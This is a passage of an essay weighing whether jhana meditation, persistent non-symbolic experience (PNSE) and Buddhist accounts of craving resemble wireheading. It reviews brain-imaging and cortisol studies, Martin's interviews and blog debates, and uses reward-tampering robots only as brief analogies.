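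Jhana fits the definition of wireheading fairly well if the reward signal is felt pleasure and the target is how the meditator's life is going. The meditator raises the signal by manipulating his own attention, but his debts and bad knee are unchanged when he stops. The awakened people in the discourses are different because they still feel bodily pain. Whether jhana also resembles wireheading in its effects depends on what it does to the brain's reward system and to the meditator's later choices.

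### What the imaging studies found

Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, reported what they called the first neural recordings of jhana. The only subject was a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice over 17 years. They recorded his brain's electrical activity with EEG and, some months later, scanned him with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. He signalled each change of state with finger taps and a mouse. The scan covered rest, preparatory concentration on the breath, and the second through fifth jhanas, stopping there because the scanner's memory ran out. He skipped the first jhana because it made his head move too much.

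Averaged over the jhanas, the signal in his nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region that helps to process reward, was 0.88 per cent higher than at rest. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, where activity correlates with reported pleasure, it was 1.44 per cent higher. Hagerty and colleagues had suspected that he might be moving rhythmically or recalling a happy scene, but regions for movement, sight, hearing and speech were less active than at rest, which counts against both. They concluded that he was stimulating his own reward system by mental means alone.

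Activity in the nucleus accumbens peaked in the second jhana, fell almost to its resting level in the third, and was below it by the fifth. Even at the peak, the activity was only moderate, though the subject compared the second jhana to unwrapping exactly the birthday present he had most wished for. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest reward signal feels enormous when the rest of the cortex is quiet. On this account, jhana works mainly by reducing what competes with the pleasure, much as a robot could point its camera only at the clean rooms.

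They also propose how the loop might work. Following one breath closely is a tiny task the meditator can complete, and each success may bring a small reward, followed at once by another task. If so, a meditator in jhana is more like Metoyer's agents that kept dropping and picking up the key to farm relief than the agents that pressed the reset button. The experiment didn't test this idea.

A study of one left-handed man is weak evidence for any of these claims. He went through the states once in the scanner and in a fixed order, so a distraction or a slow drift in the signal could look like a difference between two jhanas. The study compared the jhanas with plain rest, and Hagerty and colleagues recommended that later studies use a control that makes people happy, such as remembering a good event. Functional MRI also cannot separate dopamine from the brain's opioids, which act in nearly the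 same place. There is more direct evidence on dopamine for another practice, Yoga Nidra meditation. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which Kjaer and colleagues found signs of dopamine release during this practice in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens.

The first group study with a high-field scanner appeared as a preprint in November 2025. Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025), in *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, scanned 20 meditators who had on average about 20,500 hours of practice. For comparison, the meditators recalled the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives instead of resting, because experienced meditators may slip into meditation when they lie still. The researchers measured regional homogeneity, or how closely the activity of neighbouring points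 in the brain rises and falls together.

This measure was lower during jhana than during the control tasks in the orbitofrontal cortex and in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains many dopamine cells. Hagerty and colleagues found more activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but the results may not conflict, because the two teams measured different things against different controls. Yang and colleagues compared jhana with mental work, which may have raised the baseline. The group study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the idea that jhana drives the reward system, but it makes it risky to repeat the 2013 result as an established fact about meditators in general.

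*Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 27 brain-scanner runs with a single meditation teacher. He spent more time in one pattern of brain activity during jhana than during the control tasks. In this pattern, signals in part of the default mode network, which is active when people daydream and think about themselves, moved in the opposite direction to those in the rest of the brain. The pattern became more common as the jhanas deepened. It fits his practice well but isn't evidence about pleasure in particular.

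An EEG study by Mago and colleagues of ten meditators on a ten-day retreat is more informative about the senses. The meditators alternated between jhana and ordinary mindfulness of breathing while strings of five vowels played in the background. Occasionally a string broke the pattern by repeating a vowel at the end. The meditators reported that their senses faded more in jhana than in mindfulness. Mago and colleagues had predicted that their brains would also respond less to the odd strings in jhana, but they responded more. The brain still detected the unusual sounds, so jhana doesn't seem to block sensory input the way a photograph taped over a camera would. The study is a small preprint, and earlier studies of meditation and unexpected sounds had conflicting results.

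Mago and colleagues also found no significant difference between the two practices in heart rate or in skin conductance, a measure of arousal. That is surprising for a state that people compare to orgasm. But they averaged over four jhanas, and the later ones are calm. Meditators in this strict tradition also may not have Chapin's electric kind of experience.

### Pleasure that barely reinforces itself

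The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by reports from Nick Cammarata of OpenAI. Cammarata described jhana as far more pleasurable than sex, available whenever he wanted it and free of side effects. Yet he kept an ordinary job and social life, and he often forgot that jhana was an option, whereas few people forget that they have cocaine.

Standard models of learning from reward have trouble with this. In a simple version, a brain expects a reward *V* from some action, receives a reward *r*, and corrects its expectation by a fraction α of the difference:

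*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

Dopamine cells in the midbrain fire when a reward, *r*, is greater than the expected reward, *V*. Suppose the first jhana gives a reward of 10 every time. As *V* climbs towards 10, *r* − *V* shrinks to zero, so learning stops and the habit stops growing. But *V* is still 10, so the meditator should keep choosing jhana over anything he values at 9. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain why he would forget about jhana.

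Effort may account for some of the neglect. Alexander asked his readers to imagine a town with unlimited free food, sex, shows and good friends, and to say how many minutes away it would have to be before they visited less than once a week. The answer is probably not many. Still, jhana can take an expert little effort. The teacher whom Treves and colleagues scanned took eight and a half minutes on average to complete the whole sequence, and a drug user will go to much more trouble than that.

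Alexander's preferred explanation was that happiness and reinforcement are separate. Berridge and Kringelbach's distinction between wanting and liking implies the same separation. The woman with the electrode in her thalamus couldn't stop using the dial, while Cammarata could bring on bliss at will and forgot about it. If both reports are accurate, "reward signal" can mean at least two things in a human: how good an experience feels and how strongly it trains later choices, and jhana raises the first a great deal and the second much less. An AI agent of the kind Everitt and Hutter modelled uses a single number for both, so it can't raise its reward and then lose interest.

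The separation may be less complete than Alexander's puzzle suggests. Cammarata said that jhana made him less interested in casual sex because it was an easier source of pleasure, so it competed with at least one other reward. After Chapin learned to enter jhana, he made it the core of his practice for two months, which looks like ordinary reinforcement that later wore off.

Many of Alexander's commenters didn't believe the reports. Some accused Cammarata of lying, and others thought jhana was a hallucination. Chapin gives what he considers the reasonable version of their case, which is that if people could give themselves orgasmic pleasure by sitting still, they would do it all the time, and the practice would be as addictive as a drug. Since they don't, the argument goes, the pleasure is probably not what they claim.

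Brain scans can't yet settle whether a particular person is telling the truth. Kumar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Classification of Jhana Advanced Concentrative Absorption Meditation*, trained programs to tell jhana from control tasks and one jhana from another, apparently using scans of the same 20 meditators that Yang and colleagues had studied. The programs were right about 66 per cent of the time on average over 19 comparisons. They were right 74 per cent of the time for the first jhana against the sixth, but did worse with neighbouring states. These results make it unlikely that all the meditators were pretending, but they are far too weak to certify anyone's claim, and a distinctive pattern in the brain need not be a blissful one. *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, a 2019 EEG study, mentions a pilot that found no clear signature for each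 jhana.

Chapin answers the sceptics by arguing that people want security, company, food, purpose and novelty rather than pure pleasure. These things tend to bring pleasure, but he thinks pleasure alone is a poor substitute for them, as sugar cubes are for apple pie. He can reliably reach the fifth jhana, but after a short obsession, which he believes most people who learn jhana go through, he now returns to these states once or twice a month. People keep taking drugs because drugs come with other things. A drinker gets company, calories and perhaps some status from an expensive cocktail, whereas jhana takes concentration and can't be shown off or shared. A friend of Chapin's who drank some beers alone in a brightly lit room, paying close attention to the effects, decided that alcohol was overrated.

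This is plausible for beer, but Olds and Milner's rats kept pressing the lever with only the current as a reward. If bare pleasure soon bores an animal, the current was giving the rats something other than bare pleasure. So Chapin's answer works best when combined with the distinction between wanting and liking that Alexander's puzzle already suggested. The answer also relies on reports from people who moved on from jhana, and a meditator who stayed in it for good would be less likely to write an essay about it.

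Chapin's boredom is still useful evidence. For some weeks he felt a buzzing pleasure throughout his waking life, but he found it monotonous and changed his practice to get away from it. He had evidently kept some standard that the pleasure didn't meet, whereas a robot that has rewritten its measure to read ten has no other standard by which to find the ten monotonous.

Hagerty and colleagues were more worried. They reasoned that animals able to stimulate their own reward systems would neglect food and offspring and die out, and that a meditation that short-circuits the desire for an education could do harm. They also noted that jhana meditators report the opposite of drug tolerance, needing less effort over time to reach the same state, and that nobody had reported withdrawal. They thought the low activity in the fifth jhana might be a sign of short-term depletion. Their worry is a reasonable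 hypothesis, but the scattered reports so far don't describe meditators who starve.

### How Buddhists rank bliss and blankness

Buddhist teachers have mostly treated jhana as a tool. Ananda described concentration as part of the path to the end of desire, and many of the meditators in *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption* practise jhana to build equanimity before they turn to insight. They have busy lives, and some are not very concerned with mastering the finer differences between the jhanas.

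The order of the jhanas also counts against the idea that the aim is maximum pleasure. Intense joy comes near the beginning, and the meditator leaves it behind for contentment and then equanimity. Somebody who wanted the most intense pleasure would stop at the first or second jhana. One reader of Chapin's essay objected that each stage feels better than the last, although there is less and less of a person left to feel it. If that is true, pleasure might increase through the sequence after all, but become so quiet that outsiders don't recognise it.

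The discourses contain plainer warnings. The *Brahmajāla Sutta*, a catalogue of sixty-two mistaken views, includes the belief that a person who revels in sense pleasures has already reached nirvana, and the same belief about each of the first four jhanas. So its compilers knew of people who took bliss on demand for the goal. An early verse also warns that beings who settle in the heavens of form, or in the formless ones, keep returning to existence if they don't understand cessation. In Buddhist cosmology, a meditator who stops at jhana is reborn in those heavens.

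Buddhism doesn't regard the absence of experience any more favorably. Its cosmology includes a class of gods without perception, who have bodies but no experience. Commentators explain that ascetics end up there when they master a deep absorption and decide that perception itself is the problem. Such a god suffers nothing for an immensely long time, but when a perception arises, he falls back into the ordinary round of rebirth with none of his problems solved. The *Brahmajāla Sutta* adds that if he later becomes an ascetic and tries to remember his past, he can get back only to the moment when perception returned, and he wrongly concludes that he came into being out of nothing.

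A person who wanted only to stop feeling bad should have no objection to annihilation, but the tradition rejects the longing for it. The translator of the *Itivuttaka* highlights a passage in which the arahant avoids both "becoming and non-becoming", neither clinging to further existence nor longing to be wiped out. In *Itivuttaka 44*, the arahant's death ends all experience of body and mind. Some readers will find this hard to reconcile with the other passage, but the arahant no longer wants or fears that ending.

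The tradition still cares how things feel. In *To Māgaṇḍiya*, the Buddha says he doesn't envy pleasure-seekers because he has a delight "surpassing even heavenly bliss", and he calls nirvana the foremost ease. A critic can fairly say that he is claiming great pleasure and advertising it. According to a traditional commentary, he means the delight of an arahant's attainment based on the fourth jhana, the restful one. He also presents the delight as something that comes with being cured, and later in the conversation he refuses to accept Māgaṇḍiya's good feeling as proof of health.

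The happy monk deluks917 described would therefore be a failure by these texts' standards if he had found only happiness. An arahant is harder to classify. He isn't trying to feel as good as possible, but he has lost the distress that other people feel when things go wrong, and some of that distress may have been accurate.

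## The case that awakening is wireheading

The LessWrong commenter who first made the charge, in 2018, based it on more than the gap between what Martin's subjects felt and what their friends saw. Some people with persistent non-symbolic experience (PNSE) lost all sense of acting for themselves or forgot appointments, and they seemed unable to doubt what they felt. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

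1. People who awaken report much greater well-being than before.
2. Their bodies, behaviour and circumstances do not improve to match.
3. The practice acts on the report and not on what the report should track.
4. So the practice is wireheading.

He specified that he meant only PNSE as Martin describes it. This matters because about half of the people Martin interviewed had no current religion, and many would not count as awakened by the standards of the Buddhist discourses.

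The reasoning is the same kind that applies to the cleaning robot. If the robot's count of clean rooms rises from two to ten while eight rooms stay dirty, something must have changed how it counts. But drawing that conclusion requires someone who can check the rooms, and it is harder to say what corresponds to the rooms in a human life.

### Martin's interviews

*A Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences in Adults* (Martin, 2013) was an initial report on Martin's research, and the commenter must have worked from an early version like it. *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020) describes interviews with 319 adults. Martin found the first of them by searching books and public documents, then asked them to recommend others. Each had to report a form of PNSE that had lasted at least a year and belong to a community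 that accepted the claim. Martin met them all in person, mostly in their homes, and most interviews took 6 to 12 hours. He asked the same questions in different words to see whether the answers stayed the same.

He sorted the reports into "locations", a word he chose because "stages" or "levels" would imply that some were better than others. About 95 per cent of participants fell into the first four, and most of those were in Location 1.

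| Location | Emotions | Sense of self | Sense of choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good and bad, but the bad usually pass within seconds | Larger than the body | Present |
| 2 | Increasingly positive | No central observer | Fading |
| 3 | One constant blend of compassion, joy and love | Merging with God or an all-pervasive consciousness | Present |
| 4 | None, apart from faint traces | None | None |

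Participants in every location felt that their lives were fundamentally okay, although their circumstances had generally not improved. So the participants themselves supplied the first premise and part of the second.

Location 4 complicates the first premise. People who reached it from an earlier location said they were better off there, even though they no longer felt the joy and love of Location 3. The reading that rose therefore can't have been felt pleasure, and seems to have been more like a judgment of their lives. Participants also tended to call whichever location they were in the best one, and some did so after moving forward and then back again.

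### Where the reports and the observations disagree

The man who told Martin over dinner that he felt deeply peaceful was a retired doctor in Location 2 whom Martin had known for more than 20 years. The signs of stress that the doctor's girlfriend described also included a change of mood and worsening health. The doctor noticed none of them, although his medical training should have helped him.

Martin visited the doctor because he had begun to hear that stress could end PNSE. One woman had lost it after five years, when her father had just died, her son was unlikely to survive an illness and her husband had left her. She said she had felt her usual equanimity until the PNSE ended. Martin heard from 17 people who had once had PNSE, and nine of them had lost it during a very stressful time. He looked for current participants under similar strain, found three, including the doctor, and saw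 the same mismatch in all of them.

Three cases are not many. If only half of people under such strain failed to notice it, three out of three would still fail to notice it one time in eight. Martin also had no comparison group of bereaved people without PNSE, some of whom would surely have told an old friend over dinner that they were fine. The woman's story is more worrying for defenders of awakening, because she had no warning before her equanimity collapsed. It may have protected her until the strain became too great, or hidden the strain while it built up.

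Slate Star Codex quotes an earlier draft of the paper that contained more evidence of this kind. Participants often said they had become more aware of their bodies, so Martin arranged private yoga sessions for some of them. The instructor would put her hand on a tense muscle and ask the participant to relax it, and the participant would insist that it was already relaxed. Some white men told Martin that they could no longer be racist or sexist. He asked them to take Harvard's online implicit bias tests, and all of them showed some bias.

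The 2020 paper contains neither the yoga sessions nor the bias tests. The bias tests are the weaker evidence. Even a commenter on the Slate Star Codex review who defended such tests as reliable thought it misguided to treat a score as proof of racism. Muscle tension is a better check, because the participant and the instructor were describing the same shoulder. But the draft gives no measurements of tension, and plenty of people who have never meditated don't know that their shoulders are tight. To show that awakening made participants worse at noticing tension, Martin would have needed to test them before it happened.

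A few participants went beyond Location 4, and some of them came to serious harm. Martin describes three who passed out at home and survived because co-workers noticed they were missing and called an ambulance. He adds that people at Location 4 and beyond tend to want to isolate themselves to go deeper. These cases are the closest parallel in his paper to the rats that pressed a lever until they starved, but the parallel is partial. He attributes the collapses to a transition that disrupted basic bodily functions, not to a pleasure that kept anyone from eating.

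### How well the interviews support the premises

The way Martin recruited participants made it very likely that he would confirm the first premise. He interviewed people who said they had PNSE and others they recommended. Clinicians had told some of them that their experience resembled depersonalization, a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves, except that it was positive. Somebody who lost their sense of self and hated it would probably have been diagnosed with depersonalization and never met Martin. His interviews show that some people feel much better after such a change, but not how often the change has that effect. He also gave participants standard psychological questionnaires, which pointed to high well-being and less depression, stress and anxiety. He did not publish those results, remarking that they were hardly groundbreaking.

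He also has a reason to present PNSE favourably, because he teaches people to reach it. In a later phase of the research, he used a four-month programme of meditation and positive psychology to bring it about. His interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking (2023) covered how effective his Finders Course is and whether research on enlightenment needs control groups. That incentive makes his reports of bliss less reliable but the doctor's case more credible, because he gains nothing by telling readers that his first participant was badly stressed and didn't know it.

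Other people noticed little change in the participants, which gives the second premise a good deal of support. Participants kept their hobbies, politics and taste in clothes. Many went to work worried that they would have to explain themselves to their colleagues, and came home puzzled because nobody had seen any difference. The exceptions were people who had been depressed, whose improvement was visible to others. This suggests that other people notice a change in well-being mainly when something was visibly wrong to begin with.

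Slate Star Codex points out that some psychiatric patients suffer constantly but hold down stressful jobs, dress well and never make a social misstep, and their acquaintances have no idea. Few people would conclude that their misery isn't real. If extreme unhappiness can stay hidden, extreme happiness presumably can too, so the colleagues' failure to notice anything is weak evidence that the participants' reports were false.

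The loss of agency is less alarming than it sounds, because people can lose the feeling of choosing and still do demanding work. Martin met people in Location 4 who felt that they made no decisions, including a doctoral student, a young professor building a strong career, and a senior executive who sat on institutional boards. Some of them may have been relying on old habits, though. One reader of the review suspected that people with PNSE could keep a familiar job but might struggle in a new one, and Martin didn't test this.

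Martin did find one apparent drawback, which was that participants forgot doctor's appointments, though they could still remember to pick a child up from school every day. They knew their behaviour had got slightly worse in this respect, and they compensated by covering their homes with lists, which Martin saw on televisions, on doors and near toilets. This differs from wireheading, because a robot that had jammed its counter at ten would not put up reminders to clean.

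Other memory complaints don't fit the charge of wireheading. People near Location 4 said they had great trouble recalling their own past, yet Martin found that they talked readily about their personal history, and he could not tell them apart from other participants. If he was right, they were underrating their memory, whereas a wireheaded agent should err in its own favor. They may have become worse at judging their own minds, overrating some abilities and underrating others. But Martin tested their memory only through conversation and had no diaries or relatives to check their stories against, so even fluent anecdotes could have been mostly wrong. He also saw some people forget details of what had been said only moments before.

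The certainty that troubled the LessWrong commenter was real but not always permanent. A well-known Buddhist teacher in Location 2 insisted that a man who reported no emotion and no agency was merely stuck in a jhana. He was so sure that he entered that jhana himself so Martin could interview him in it and compare the answers. Then one of the teacher's advanced students began to experience the same condition as the man. The teacher listened to both of them, accepted that he might have been wrong, and later experienced the condition himself.

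Whether the third premise holds depends on what the doctor's report was meant to describe. "Deeply peaceful" may have been an accurate description of how he felt. If he also said he was sleeping normally, he was wrong about a plain fact. Awakening would then have interfered with his senses or beliefs, much as a photograph taped over a camera would, but only if he would have noticed his insomnia had he not awakened. Martin doesn't say how the doctor had taken earlier losses, so nobody can tell.

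The premise also assumes that a practice caused the awakening. About 14 per cent of participants had never meditated or practised contemplative prayer, and PNSE came to some people while playing with a cat or reaching for the soap in the shower. If such a person's sense of well-being no longer depends on the facts, he resembles the robot whose counter jammed through wear, and he hasn't wireheaded himself.

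### Stress hormones

Martin relied mostly on conversation, but psychologists have compared what people say about stress with what their bodies do. *Brief mindfulness meditation training alters psychological and neuroendocrine responses* (Creswell, Pacilio and colleagues, 2014), a study at Carnegie Mellon University, found something like the doctor's mismatch. Its subjects were 66 healthy volunteers from two university campuses, with an average age of about 22 and no experience of meditation. Over three days, 31 of them listened to three 25-minute recordings that taught mindfulness of the breath and body. The other 35 spent the same time learning to analyse poems.

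Each volunteer then spent five minutes telling two deliberately cold evaluators why they would make a good administrative assistant. For another five minutes they counted backwards from 2,083 in seventeens, starting again whenever they made a mistake. They marked on a line how stressed, anxious and insecure they felt. The researchers took saliva samples to measure cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress.

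Creswell and colleagues predicted that mindfulness training would lower both reported stress and cortisol. The mindfulness group did report less stress than the poetry group, but their cortisol rose more. Blood pressure didn't differ significantly between the groups. Cortisol rose most in people who had scored low on a mindfulness questionnaire before the training.

The volunteers may have expected meditation to calm them and reported what they expected. The researchers tried to prevent this by advertising "attention training" without mentioning meditation, though volunteers told to watch their breath might have guessed what it was. Creswell and colleagues suggest instead that beginners were working hard to cope, which made the evaluators seem less threatening but used more of the body's resources. If so, the volunteers' reports may have been accurate. Cortisol can rise with effort as well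 as distress, and nobody has shown that feelings ought to match it.

The same laboratory later got a very different result. In *Acceptance lowers stress reactivity*, Lindsay, Young and colleagues randomly assigned 153 stressed adults to one of three courses of 15 smartphone lessons. One taught people to monitor their experience and accept it, another taught monitoring alone, and the third taught ordinary reflection and problem-solving. Participants then had to defend themselves against a false charge of shoplifting and do the same subtraction. Among the 144 who completed the assessments, cortisol and systolic blood pressure rose less in those taught acceptance than in either of the other groups. All three groups reported moderate stress.

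Acceptance, as Lindsay and colleagues define it, is close to equanimity, the part of the training that most resembles awakening. In this trial, acceptance calmed the body, the opposite of what we would expect if the second premise were true. One of the authors, Shinzen Young, is the meditation teacher whose system the lessons used, so he had a stake in the outcome. But the researchers had registered their predictions publicly, and the evaluators didn't know which course each participant had taken.

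Other results fall between these two. Brown, Weinstein and Creswell (2012), in *Trait Mindfulness Modulates Neuroendocrine and Affective Responses to Social Evaluative Threat*, found weaker cortisol responses in people who were more mindful by disposition. In *Brief mindfulness-based training and mindfulness trait attenuate psychological stress in university students*, mindfulness training lowered perceived stress but affected cortisol no more than a simple painting activity did. *Investigating differential effects of socio-emotional and mindfulness-based online interventions on mental health* describes a project that compared three kinds of training before the same sort of stress test. Attention training had no reliable effect on cortisol, while the two courses with daily partner exercises lowered it.

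None of these studies replicated the 2014 rise in cortisol, so it is weak evidence that meditation in general hides stress. The smartphone trial is equally weak evidence that awakening is healthy. These experiments mostly trained beginners for days or weeks, whereas Martin's participants had lived with PNSE for about ten years on average.

### Buddhism as a "guide to wireheading"

In *Peanut Butter*, deluks917 told Jacob that an enlightened monk really is fulfilled and enjoys the experience on a deep level. His version of the charge therefore doesn't depend on a mismatch between what meditators report and what their bodies show. Jacob thought that people swing between pleasure and suffering, and that nirvana replaces the swings with a steady level that is better than death. He thought wireheading could do better by keeping him permanently at the level of his present peak experiences.

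In the first version of the argument, the meditator misreads his own condition. The monk in deluks917's version has instead stopped responding to things mostly outside himself, such as the danger that AI will destroy the world. A hormone test that confirmed the monk's contentment would therefore not weaken deluks917's argument.

He declines both wireheading and nirvana because ending his own suffering isn't his only goal. He might accept wireheading if everything in the world were fine, though he isn't sure even then. He also thinks he suffers because of his ties to his sense of self, and he doesn't know whether he wants to cut them. He reasons like the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, which protects its present measure whether or not that measure is sound. His refusal therefore shows what he values now, but it doesn't show that the monk has made an error.

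Jacob added an objection from Nietzsche, whose "last men" say they have discovered happiness. On this view, people create and change things only because they suffer, and someone who gave up suffering would become more like a rock. A commenter on the interview doubted this, writing that fear and suffering also cause mistakes, and that many people say they could change themselves only after accepting how they were. Both he and Jacob were making claims about what usually motivates people, and neither offered more than examples.

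Gordon Seidoh Worley, who practises Zen, conceded in a reply to deluks917 on LessWrong that some forms of Buddhism are arguably about wireheading, but said that many are not. Zen belongs to the Mahāyāna branch, and its purpose is for all beings to suffer less. Practitioners work on their own suffering partly because they are among those beings, and partly because people caught up in delusions tend to help others badly. In Worley's account, they don't try to reach nirvana, except perhaps when everyone could reach it together.

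His reply refutes the claim that Buddhism as a whole aims at private happiness. But it describes what Zen practitioners intend, and a practice can have unintended effects. If meditation hid the doctor's insomnia from him, it would do the same to someone who meditated for the sake of all beings, and that person might also be slower to notice strain in others. Worley could answer that Zen makes people more perceptive, but that would be a claim about results, which researchers could test.

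### A study that could decide the matter

The researchers would have to measure people before they awakened, which Martin's interviews could not do. They could randomly assign half of a group of volunteers to a course like his four-month programme and the other half to an equally absorbing course without meditation. For a year or more, the volunteers would rate their own well-being each day. Instruments would record their sleep, muscle tension and cortisol, and partners who didn't know the purpose of either course would report on their mood, health and reliability. The volunteers would also have to guess the instruments' readings and their partners' reports, because someone can feel peaceful after a bad night without believing they slept well.

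Let *T* be a person's condition according to the instruments and the partner, and *R* the person's own rating, both out of 10. A simple model of the ratings is:

*R* = *a* + *bT*

Here *a* is a constant lift and *b* is how strongly the rating responds to the person's condition. Suppose *T* is 7 in an ordinary week and 2 in a week of bereavement, and that before the course *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the ratings are also 7 and 2. A course that only raised *a* to 2 would produce ratings of 9 and 4, and the person could still tell a bad week from a good one. A course that changed *a* to 9 and *b* to 0 would produce 9 in both weeks. The retired doctor sounds like the second case, but one dinner in a terrible week can't show how his ratings varied.

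If *T* rose along with the ratings, because people slept better and their partners found them healthier, the second premise would be false. If *b* fell towards zero only in the meditation group while *T* stayed the same, the commenter would have good evidence for his charge. A rise in *a* with *b* and *T* unchanged would be harder to interpret. It would look like wireheading if the earlier ratings had been right, and like a repair if they had been too low.

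Ordinary ratings can be too low. deluks917 told Jacob about an online game in which his score had stayed at 380 for a long time. After a good run he reached 450, then played for six more hours and fell back to 420. The day before, 420 would have been his highest score ever, but now it seemed unbearably low and he felt like a failure.

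## The case that craving is the wireheading

The 420 points hurt deluks917 because he had come to feel he needed 450. In his series on Buddhism, Kaj Sotala blamed craving for such needs. He argued that craving makes people try to end the hurt and lose sight of what the hurt was about, and that this resembles wireheading. If he is right, weakening craving should help people see their aims more clearly, so even someone who doesn't mind suffering would have a reason to do it.

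### From a wish to a false belief

On Sotala's account, craving comes from one set of motivational systems in the brain. Other systems also move people to act, but craving is usually the most noticeable motivation. Each craving rests on the assumptions that a person needs some particular thing to be happy and can't get it without craving it. Sotala thinks both assumptions are false, but that people who crave something mainly notice the evidence for these assumptions.

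He explains the mechanism with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain guesses what is causing its sensory input and revises the guess when the input doesn't fit. He illustrates this with an experiment in which one eye sees a portrait of Isaac Newton and the other sees a house. Most people report that the two pictures alternate. Whichever picture the brain settles on, the input from the eye seeing the other picture contradicts it.

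Sotala suggests that craving adds a contradiction of its own. Suppose someone's sore muscle sends a pain signal. Craving supplies the prediction "I am not in pain", and the brain looks for something that fits both. If shifting his weight ends the pain, he does that. If he has painkillers, he imagines having taken them. That fits the prediction but not the signal, so he fetches them. If nothing helps, the contradiction persists, and Sotala thinks the stronger it is, the more the person suffers.

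Two cravings can also contradict each other. Sotala imagines that he has broken an important promise to a friend. Confessing would end his guilt but make the friend angry, so he wants both to confess and to keep quiet. At worst he goes back and forth between the two plans and carries out neither.

Craving resembles wireheading in its false prediction. Sotala argues that if craving could overwrite experience completely, people would sit still and hallucinate a perfect world. The senses prevent this when the facts are plain, as with a sore muscle, but they help less when the facts are uncertain or out of sight. Someone who badly wants to be loved can read interest into every remark. Someone grieving a friend may keep going over what they should have done, as though wanting it enough could bring the friend back. Both resemble the cleaning robot that marks every room clean on its map without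 looking.

One commenter pointed out that alternately seeing Newton and a house doesn't hurt, so a contradiction alone can't cause suffering. Sotala agreed that this counted against his theory, and said he had since thought of a better explanation but hadn't written it up. His argument about wireheading doesn't depend on the details of predictive processing, only on the claim that craving steers people by how things feel instead of how they turn out.

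### The dentist

His main example is a dental operation that will be unpleasant now and useful later. Suppose the operation will cause the patient 3 units of unpleasantness, an untreated tooth will cause 20 over the coming year, and merely thinking about the drill causes 0.5. A patient who adds everything up compares 3.5 with 20 and makes an appointment. A patient with a strong craving for comfort feels 0.5 worse when he thinks about the drill, so he turns to something else before he has compared the totals, and he ends up with the 20 units from the untreated tooth.

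A patient with equanimity finds the thought of the drill just as unpleasant, but he can keep it in mind long enough to weigh it, so he goes to the dentist. Sotala therefore thinks that weakening craving can make people *better* at acting on bad feelings. They can look at a bad consequence, notice how bad it is and choose something else.

The patient who stays at home fails by his own standard, because even if he wants only comfort, he ends up with less of it. This gives Sotala an advantage over people who call a contented meditator a wirehead, since they may have to judge the meditator by a standard that the meditator rejects.

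Sotala links the example to Goodhart's law. Unpleasant feelings tend to accompany things that are bad for a person's goals, which is why people are built to avoid such feelings. But the two don't always go together, and someone who tries hard enough to avoid unpleasantness will sacrifice the goals that avoiding it was supposed to protect.

Whether craving is wireheading in the strict sense depends on how the person tries to feel better. The patient who stops thinking about his tooth raises his reading of how well he is doing by shutting out bad news while the tooth decays, which fits the definition. Someone who craves cake and eats it hasn't interfered with that reading. If he eats so much that he ruins his health, that is Goodhart's law but not wireheading. Sotala's milder claim that craving looks similar to wireheading is about right.

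Craving can spoil longer plans too. A person who craves a feeling of accomplishment will tend to reject any plan that starts with weeks of not feeling accomplished, even if it would achieve more. Sotala also imagines someone whose best option gives him a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Without craving, he concentrates on securing that chance, but with it he may find the thought of dying so unacceptable that he can't plan at all. Sotala admits that craving sometimes works better here, because the estimate might be wrong, and a person who refuses to accept it might find a safer option.

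Sotala applies the same reasoning to the state of the world. One reader had given up meditation because he thought enlightened people delude themselves into believing the world is good. Sotala replied that people can more easily admit how bad the world is if their happiness doesn't depend on it being good. That is plausible, but people who are able to look at bad news may still choose not to.

### What is left to want

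Another reader asked why the wish to affect the world isn't also like wireheading if the pursuit of pleasure is. Sotala answered that it can be. He thinks any goal can come from craving, from other motives or from a mixture, and people show which it is by how they react to obstacles. Suppose two people give money to the same charity and receive a report that it achieves nothing. One can't bear to finish the report and keeps giving, which protects a feeling at the expense of the people she meant to help. The other is just as disappointed but reads to the end and gives elsewhere.

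A drawback of Sotala's answer is that nobody can identify craving from what a person wants. For example, deluks917's constant worry about AI could be craving or a clear view of a real danger. Sotala's test would be whether deluks917 could take in evidence that he was worrying about the wrong thing.

The same reader then asked what values somebody could still have if nothing felt bad to them. The reader would say they go to the dentist because they value their health, and the only reason they could give for valuing it is that being unhealthy feels bad. An enlightened person couldn't give that reason, and so perhaps couldn't give reasons for doing anything.

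Sotala replied that values come before feelings. A person playing a fast sport well enjoys it because he is succeeding, and the enjoyment isn't what makes it a success. He cited appraisal theories of emotion, in which the brain first judges what an event means for a person's goals and the feeling follows from that judgment. If so, a person could stop being driven by the feeling and keep the goals. But he admitted he had no complete theory of how people make decisions when they aren't driven by feelings.

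Meditation had put him in a state without craving for a few hours, and he tested it by standing under the coldest water his shower would produce. He gasped, the water forced him to his knees, and his heart raced for minutes afterwards. Yet he wasn't sure that he had felt uncomfortable at any point. He got out because he thought staying might be unhealthy.

In terms of the four points of change, the cold still registered strongly, but its link to action had weakened, and he acted on a belief about health instead. Sotala's theory predicts this pattern. However, the evidence is one man's recollection of an altered state, reconstructed from notes, and he warned that he might be misremembering it. The experience lasted hours, so it shows at most what a mind without craving can do for a short time.

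The reader still objected that the account was amoral and would work as well for a murderer. Sotala agreed. He understood that samurai had meditated to fear death less and fight better, and he thought this was why many traditions consider moral training at least as important as meditation. So even if his argument succeeds, it shows only that people with less craving pursue their aims more clearly, not that their aims are good.

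### A difference of kind or of degree

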